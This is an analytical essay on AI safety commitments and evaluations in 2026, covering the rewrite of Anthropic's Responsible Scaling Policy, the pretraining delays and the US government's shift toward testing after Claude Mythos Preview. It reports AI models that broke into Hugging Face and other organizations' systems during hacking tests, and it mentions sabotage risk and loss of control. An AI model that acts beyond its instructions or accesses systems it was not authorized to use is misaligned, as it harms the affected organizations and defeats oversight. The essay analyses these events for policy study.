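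Righetti predicted much of this in 2024, when he complained that good results never settle anything. A cautious company might respond to such evidence by adding safeguards, as Anthropic did, while a government already reluctant to regulate can use the same evidence to justify waiting.

One of the policy's AI research thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But it wrote that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. Because of this uncertainty, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. It had promised such reports when it launched the previous model.

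Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the threshold. Williams and Freund explained that the new version has a single threshold for AI research, roughly the higher of the two it replaced. A model crosses this threshold if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under the old policy, if a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misalignment to acceptable levels. Anthropic no longer promises to make that case, though its new reports may address some of the same questions.

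Anthropic had not improvised the change in those two weeks, though the timing looks bad. An employee said staff had been able to see early discussion of a similar policy since January 2025 and drafts for at least three months. The old threshold may also have been a poor one, but people outside the company can't easily tell whether it was replacing a bad threshold or avoiding an inconvenient one. Kasirzadeh had feared that Anthropic would keep redefining the safety levels it had left vague, and here it removed a threshold it had already defined.

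### What replaced the commitment to pause

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy: the ambiguous results made it hard to convince the public, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards for higher levels were very hard for one company to provide. It cited a RAND report that found that the strictest security standard, meant to stop the world's most capable attackers, was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would violate the spirit of the policy.

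| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, with an exception if rivals are less careful | No commitment to pause |
| Security against governments | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Existing level 3 safeguards | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Plans for better safeguards | Requirements attached to each safety level | A published "roadmap" of goals that are not binding |
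| Public account of risk | Mainly reports on individual models | Risk reports every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones |

The old commitment always had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version required only that a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

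Williams and Freund described the new policy as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if its rivals did not match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar.

The roadmap's goals vary a lot in difficulty. One is to find a way to attack Anthropic's own systems that works better than the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program. Another required the company only to launch ambitious security research projects, whether or not they succeeded. Anthropic had launched them by April, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

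The risk reports may be more useful, because Anthropic has to explain both what a model can do and why it went ahead with the model. But Anthropic decides what to redact. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if Anthropic had heavily redacted a report on a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields that matter for international security. The April revision allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request reviews in other cases.

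Version 3.0 also left out hacking, which earlier versions had listed as a capability to watch but without a formal threshold. Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. This decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes act on what it learns about a model's dangerous capabilities, but weaker evidence for if-then commitments, because Anthropic made one of its most restrictive release decisions without a threshold for hacking.

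### Karnofsky's second thoughts

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, after pushing for it for about a year. He now thinks that in 2023 the advocates, including himself, overestimated how well evaluations would inform the world about risk and how willing politicians would be to treat AI as dangerous until someone proved it safe.

He gave up the idea of a single line between safe and dangerous models. The original plan needed a line that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious harm, but late enough that the evidence would persuade governments. More than nine months after Anthropic activated level 3, he still saw no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. He expected companies to spend a long time in this position. He thought a company that paused on its own during that time would probably look alarmist while its competitors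 got ahead.

He also said Anthropic's staff knew that declaring a model over one of the next thresholds could force the company to stop or slow its work, possibly for years, because nobody knew how to protect the weights from a determined government in time. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, but he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

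Karnofsky's account warrants some caution because he was arguing for a change and his family has a financial interest in Anthropic. But the account does not flatter Anthropic, and it fits what critics had predicted about developers that grade their own models. It also suggests a problem with if-then commitments. The more a company stands to lose by crossing a threshold, the more reason it has to find that it hasn't. A weaker penalty would make honest reporting easier, but would also give the company less reason to prepare.

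He considered the misuse filters a partial success. Making them work took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, including those that run the models, handle customers' complaints and deal with partner companies. He believed that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have achieved the same resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. He was unsure whether this had been worth the effort. He was more doubtful about security, where a focus on protecting the model weights may have drawn attention away from ordinary precautions that guard against many kinds of attack.

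Karnofsky also considered public reporting a success. When Anthropic activated level 3, it wrote a report explaining why it thought its safeguards were good enough. When employees later proposed changes to the filters, colleagues pointed out that the company would have to justify the changes in the next report. Karnofsky concluded that policies work best when they set ambitious but achievable goals and when failure would be embarrassing. He did not think the threat of a pause had ever made staff put safety targets above everything else.

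### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He was glad that the company had admitted the change openly and in advance, but thought the change would make later agreements between companies and governments harder. He advised readers to treat Anthropic's new commitments as statements of intent.

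His best evidence is what employees had said earlier. When a critic complained that it was unclear when the policy would require a pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and accused the critic of not having read the policy. He cited its first version, in which Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of its models if its safeguards could not keep up. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

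After the rewrite, Hubinger maintained that he had meant only that the policy clearly stated where the lines were, not that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded that the text of the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments seem much more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgment and included himself in the criticism, but still thought the new policy was better.

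Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn. He said that stopping training models while competitors were "blazing ahead" would not help anyone. He also said that if all the competitors transparently did the right thing about catastrophic risks, Anthropic would do as well or better. Mowshowitz replied that being only as responsible as the least responsible major rival would reassure nobody, though he expected Anthropic to do better than that.

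Not all the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy. Habryka thought it was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted people to hold the company accountable for having made the promise. Painter saw the change as more evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that without clear thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

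Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to see it more favorably. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. Relying on the old exception for careless rivals would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They still regretted losing the pause as a warning, because a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release will not get the same reaction. They also argued that if competition is the main obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for strong regulation.

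If-then commitments lose much of their value if a company may not honor them. In the earlier illustration, the worried person gained 48.3 from a commitment with fairly accurate tests. If the company has only an even chance of adding the safeguards when the tests trigger the commitment, that gain falls to 24.1, and the skeptic's falls from 1.0 to about 0.5. Both people would still prefer the commitment to nothing, but the worried person has a much stronger reason to demand safeguards immediately, as Miotti did.

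### Other companies and results without consequences

Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging other companies to adopt similar measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the policy's first version, and some companies have since built biological-weapons filters like the ones Anthropic uses for level 3. This is evidence that companies copy one another's safety practices, although frameworks with the same format may not be equally strict.

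Williams and Freund, however, feared that companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting the risk reports or the roadmap. If companies promise to be careful only if their rivals are, each can wait for the others to go first.

When OpenAI's o1 model was new, Leicht warned in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that companies were teaching people to ignore alarming test results by releasing models alongside results that made no difference to the release. He thought the tests only showed where the technology was heading, which made dramatic warnings about current models exaggerated. If the tests did reveal a serious danger, he argued, the release was a scandal and evaluators should openly call for the company to stop. Once o1 had been in use for a while without causing substantial harm, skeptics could cite it as a reason to dismiss the next warning.

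As a remedy, Leicht proposed that someone attach a recommendation to the results, ranging from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". Evaluators would also state whether a finding concerns the current model or future ones, so that people could later check who had raised a false alarm.

Activating level 3 partly answers Leicht, because test results did lead to stronger safeguards, but the model still went on sale. Karnofsky feared the opposite mistake, that a company would stop over evidence most people found unconvincing and lose credibility. Both risks are real when test results are ambiguous. If evaluators made a clear recommendation, people would at least know how confident they were in their own warning.

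### The delays of 2026

Companies did slow down in 2026, but none is known to have done so because a model reached a threshold. In an accident during a hacking test in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

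Anthropic also made temporary changes to its pace of development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step. But he wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify across the leading companies, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Later in September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in general, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up with what the models could do (Amodei, 2026).

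On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay, which he described as proactive. The relevant passage appears in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

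When he explained the delay, he did not mention a test result or a threshold either. The delay resembles an if-then commitment in one way, since Anthropic would not train the model until its safeguards improved. But Anthropic chose the standard and the timing itself, under a policy that lets it pause whenever it sees fit. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

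Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The pause is closer to the original idea because it holds models back while protections are inadequate. But the stated reason was again the condition of the safeguards, not a particular test score.

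Some signs suggest that the delay was more than a gesture. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The share price rose about 7% after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect much damage to the business. One reader on LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a trick.

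Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gave a median estimate that the pretraining delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though it thought its model slightly underestimated the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research would continue during the six weeks.

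The group saw more promise in another part of the announcement, Anthropic's plan to experiment with waiting 14 days before using each significantly more powerful model to help develop its successors. If the company kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, Lifland expected it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explained that the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

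All these figures depend on one group's assumptions about how AI will speed up its own development. They also measure only how much later dangerous systems would arrive. Amodei said he wanted to use the time to protect the weights and improve alignment, and that work could reduce the risk by more than a delay of two or three days would on its own.

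## Whether governments and skeptics were persuaded

METR and Karnofsky hoped that test results would bring together people who disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was. Governments adopted the tests quickly, but they started before the tests had found much danger. The Trump administration is the harder case, because many of its officials dismissed AI safety until 2026.

### Agreement before the results

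In November 2023, Britain held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. Britain and the United States announced their testing institutes at around the same time. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

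Officials were probably responding to the sudden success of ChatGPT and to public warnings from famous researchers, including Hinton and Bengio. They can't have been responding to alarming test results, because the results had been mostly reassuring. ARC had found that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself, and OpenAI's study of biological planning, published four months before the Seoul summit, had found at most a mild uplift.

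These early agreements support only part of the advocates' claim. Governments with very different views agreed that someone should run the tests, as METR had expected. But agreeing to testing is easy for a government and doesn't commit it to any response if the results are bad. The AI Now Institute later wrote that the "superficial consensus on guardrails" of 2023 had quickly fallen away. It cited OpenAI's Sam Altman, who told Congress that regulation was "essential" and within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision.

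In September 2025, California's Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. He had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, the year before and asked for policy based on evidence. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December. The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Developers that sign it agree to evaluate their most capable models for several specific dangers, including loss of control, and to decide in advance how much risk would be unacceptable.

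By then, OpenAI's o3 had outscored most virologists on a written test, and Anthropic had activated its level 3 safeguards. These stronger results may have helped SB 53 and the RAISE Act pass, but legislators could vote for the laws without finding the results convincing, even if they doubted that AI would ever be catastrophic. Both laws are mostly process regulation in Casper and colleagues' sense. They make companies explain how they manage risk, but they don't name a capability at which a company has to stop.

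### The administration that did not want to hear about safety

On the first day of his second term, Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about ...". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* cites similar remarks by other officials, including David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, who spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". In June 2025, the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

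CAISI nevertheless kept testing models, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Goldman's *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026). Those results do not seem to have changed the administration's general policy. As late as March 20, 2026, the White House published a plan for AI legislation that would have largely given companies free rein, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*

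Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws led Vance to hold a conference call about AI security with the heads of the leading technology companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what the model could do to the financial sector. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), the president's chief of staff was receptive to his concerns and helped reopen contact with Anthropic, which had been in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

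When Anthropic wanted to expand access to Mythos Preview from about 50 companies to 120, White House officials opposed the plan on security grounds. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that they had no specific legal power to block a release and no concrete threshold for doing so. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the arrangement "informal, highly improvised". AI companies, by contrast, write their thresholds down, though they sometimes change them later.

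On May 5, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the government had also renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The next day, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on television that future models with dangerous abilities should be released only after being "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". This was close to what Miotti had asked for in 2023, and much stricter than an if-then commitment.

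Within days of announcing the new agreements, CAISI's staff were ordered to take the announcement off the website, without explanation. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a "knife fight" among three groups. The Commerce Department wanted civilian testing, national-security officials wanted intelligence agencies to test the models, and aides close to the industry wanted as little regulation as possible. On May 21, Trump put off signing an executive order hours before its planned announcement. CyberScoop reported that the draft would have given federal agencies 90 days to test new models.

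### What the June order asks for

On June 2, Trump signed a narrower order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), to develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Developers' participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

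Like an if-then commitment, the order sets a threshold, but it doesn't require a developer whose model crosses it to add safeguards or delay the release. Most of the order's requirements concern defense. Agencies must strengthen the government's own computer systems and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended similar measures.

Sacks had left his White House post by then but still had a lot of influence. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, he obtained the 30-day limit and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. He and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, also pushed for the clause against licensing. The White House denied that the result was oversight. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, it said that such "government overreach" would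 have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

The government's actions that month were less restrained. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organizations before a wider release, according to a report in The Intercept summarized in Stratfor's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI To Limit Release of Next Frontier Model* (2026). In practice, companies faced restrictions but had no published rule that would have let them predict when restrictions would come.

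### Why officials changed their minds

The timing suggests that Mythos Preview influenced the administration, which was promoting a hands-off approach in March and discussing government review in early May. On April 7, Anthropic published test results, showed that the model had exploited flaws in real software, and declined to sell the model to the public. But officials could have been reacting to any of these, and they were under other pressures too.

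Test scores alone are a weak explanation for the new policy. CAISI had been producing results for more than a year without a comparable reaction, although earlier models were less capable. When Hassett explained the policy, he talked about models that "could potentially create vulnerabilities", not benchmarks.

Working attacks better explain why officials were persuaded. Bessent didn't need to understand a benchmark to see why flaws in banking software mattered. Officials could also check the claim for themselves, and the NSA was soon using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. This is consistent with the idea that evaluations persuaded officials, because Anthropic found the attacks by testing what its model could do, but nobody had to infer the danger from a score. In biology, by contrast, experts still disagree about what a high score means for a novice in a laboratory.

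Anthropic's decision to withhold the model may have made its warning more credible, since companies rarely turn away customers without a reason. But the government's concern did not depend on a company withholding its own product. Officials restricted foreign access to Fable 5 just after Anthropic released it publicly, and they approached OpenAI about a model it was preparing to release.

National-security officials had their own reasons to want a role. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* cites one source as saying that a framework for testing AI used by government was already under development before the release of Mythos Preview. The administration also wanted the model for its own agencies, even while defending in court its decision to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Mythos Preview probably strengthened the position of officials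 who already wanted more control over advanced AI.

Personnel changes may also have helped. The Week's *AI* quotes a commentator who thought Sacks's departure in March had left Silicon Valley with one less way to pitch its agenda to Trump. But Sacks still managed to weaken the June order, which suggests that his departure mattered less than it first appeared.

Public opinion better explains what happened later in the year. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A September poll can't show what influenced officials in April, but opposition to data centers was already a problem for Republicans in the spring and would have made a purely hands-off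 policy harder to defend.

The working attacks were probably the most important cause, because they gave security officials an argument that their colleagues couldn't easily dismiss. But that argument led only to a voluntary scheme, and its opponents soon regained much of their influence.

### The dangers that officials accepted

Goldman noted that officials were presenting the new tests as a response to immediate national-security risks rather than existential ones. What they adopted reflected this distinction.

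| Danger | Evidence by late 2026 | What the administration did |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Working attacks on real software | Ordered classified benchmarks, asked for early access and limited who could use some models |
| Biological weapons | High scores on written tests, but no clear effect on novices in a laboratory | Left them out of the June benchmarks |
| AI agents going beyond their instructions | Break-ins at real organizations during hacking tests | Signed a voluntary accord with companies on controls and audits |
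| Permanent loss of human control | Theoretical arguments, and incidents that match only parts of them | Included no measure aimed at it in the June order or the accord |

The accord in the third row came on September 29, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Trump and the heads of several leading AI companies signed it at the White House. The companies promised to work to ensure that their systems would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". They also agreed to have independent auditors assess whether the systems worked as their designers intended.

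Real break-ins, rather than test results, led officials who had mainly worried about what people might do with a model to also ask what a model might do on its own. That is a question about propensity, and it is part of the concern about loss of control.

The accord gives the government little power to follow up. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story published by NPR, reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The companies were already taking some of the steps in it. According to the accord's text, it "may make sense" to turn those steps into law over time, but on the same day Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and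 expected hacking incidents to have greater consequences as models improved.

### Whether secret results can be common evidence

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the order. Those officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government.

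Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role, and his argument was about competition with China, with no mention of extinction risk. CAISI had published findings of serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Budd wanted American businesses to see such findings before choosing a model. He also thought open results helped other researchers. Budd valued the tests for reasons of his own, as METR and Karnofsky had hoped people would, but the tests could be useful to him in this way only if he and others could read the results.

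The rules for the new tests also stayed mostly secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework would test hacking ability. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, described an exemption for some of the models whose weights anyone can download.

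By September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), only big companies had read the framework, and the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer therefore could not know, as its largest competitors could, what standard the government might apply to it.

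The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for documents about the US AI evaluation framework. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the group received 132 pages, almost all blacked out. Its lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, called the secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for mistakes that openness could prevent. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that around the start of November, the administration declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

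On November 8, the Associated Press reported that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its sources were two former officials who did not want to be named. The center had by then been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". It had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics feared the White House might change or suppress findings the industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

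There are good reasons to keep some of this material secret. A detailed description of a successful attack could help criminals, and a company that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them. Secret tests can still protect people if the NSA uses the results to warn a software company about a flaw.

However, the government could protect these details and still publish success rates, the general kind of task, and the test's main weaknesses. UK AISI did this with Mythos Preview without publishing a usable attack, which let Epoch AI examine the figures along with other evidence.

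When a benchmark is classified, nobody outside the government can tell whether a model has crossed the NSA's threshold, or whether the agency has moved the threshold to suit a company it favors. People who already trust the agency may accept its conclusion, but the results give everyone else no reason to change their minds.

The administration cited national security for its June restrictions on Anthropic's models. Dozens of researchers and technology workers replied in an open letter, quoted by PBS, that the administration had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Published test results might have shown whether Fable 5 was much more dangerous than the models it replaced, but without them the public had to decide which side to believe.

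### Skeptics and the charge of marketing

Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear for commercial gain long before Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quoted his claim that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture is when companies shape rules to suit themselves, for example by supporting requirements that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. Mythos Preview didn't change his mind. In the days after the announcement, he was among the critics who again accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, according to Small (2026).

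Many people in computer security were also unconvinced that the danger was as great as the headlines suggested. A month after the launch, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) described their reaction as "more measured" than that of governments. They questioned the size of the effect, but not necessarily Anthropic's honesty.

Anthropic stood to gain from its warning, because a model supposedly too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of attention, and large companies were eager to get access. But the warning could still be true, and UK AISI's tests and Epoch AI's review both found a real advance in the ability to exploit flaws. The charge that the warning was marketing therefore doesn't explain the main result. It is stronger against the claims that outsiders found hardest to check, such as how much better the model was at discovering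 flaws.

The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss because it concerns what governments do with the results. A secret framework that the largest companies have read fits Sacks's warning much better than a published test would. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* accepts that Mythos moved AI risk "from theory to reality for many", but warns against drawing the wrong lessons from it. Someone can therefore believe the test results and still distrust the people who want to act on them.

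James Pethokoukis, a commentator who favors faster technological progress, took roughly this position in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026). He thought it no longer mattered for policy whether Anthropic had exaggerated, because the political debate had already shifted. "It didn't change the right answer," he added. As the title suggests, he was more open to grading AI models than to making companies ask permission to release them.

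Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, was suspicious for a different reason. She called the change of policy "a 180", but worried that the administration wanted to use the tests as a political tool. "Evaluations are a policy tool, they are not actually data-driven," she told Goldman. That is too sweeping for evaluations in general, since anyone can count how often a model breaks into a test network, but it is a reasonable worry about tests whose thresholds and results the government can keep secret.

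Vance changed the most visibly of the officials, first mocking "hand-wringing about safety" and later questioning company heads about it himself. Lutnick had promised to free innovators from the old institute's standards, and his department later signed agreements to test their models. Both men changed their positions on the risk of hacking, but neither is on record as accepting Carlsmith's argument about AI systems that seek power. Casey Newton of Platformer, who disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic, welcomed the administration's reversal and wrote that officials should have taken these fears seriously all along.

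### Expert agreement and the bills in Congress

Experts do not fully agree either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio led and more than 100 experts helped write, is the broadest attempt to establish where they agree. They agreed that models were becoming more capable in areas such as biology and hacking, and that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. They still disagreed about how likely loss of control is. They also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait for strong evidence may leave people unprotected.

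Better tests can ease this dilemma but not remove it. The results on hacking came early enough for Anthropic to give defenders a head start. No comparable demonstration exists for biological weapons, and the most convincing one would be an attack.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals that would greatly expand the role of evaluations in American law, according to Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish government evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

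| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter | Places government evaluators inside AI companies and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

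The MONITOR Act comes closest to Hassett's comparison with drug approval, and would put more of the burden of proof on developers. The SAFE AI Act would address one complaint from Charnock and colleagues, that outside testers see too little of a company's models and internal results. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, during which companies could release several new generations of models. None of the proposals had become law, and any that passed would go to Trump, who had promised in September not to support "guardrails".
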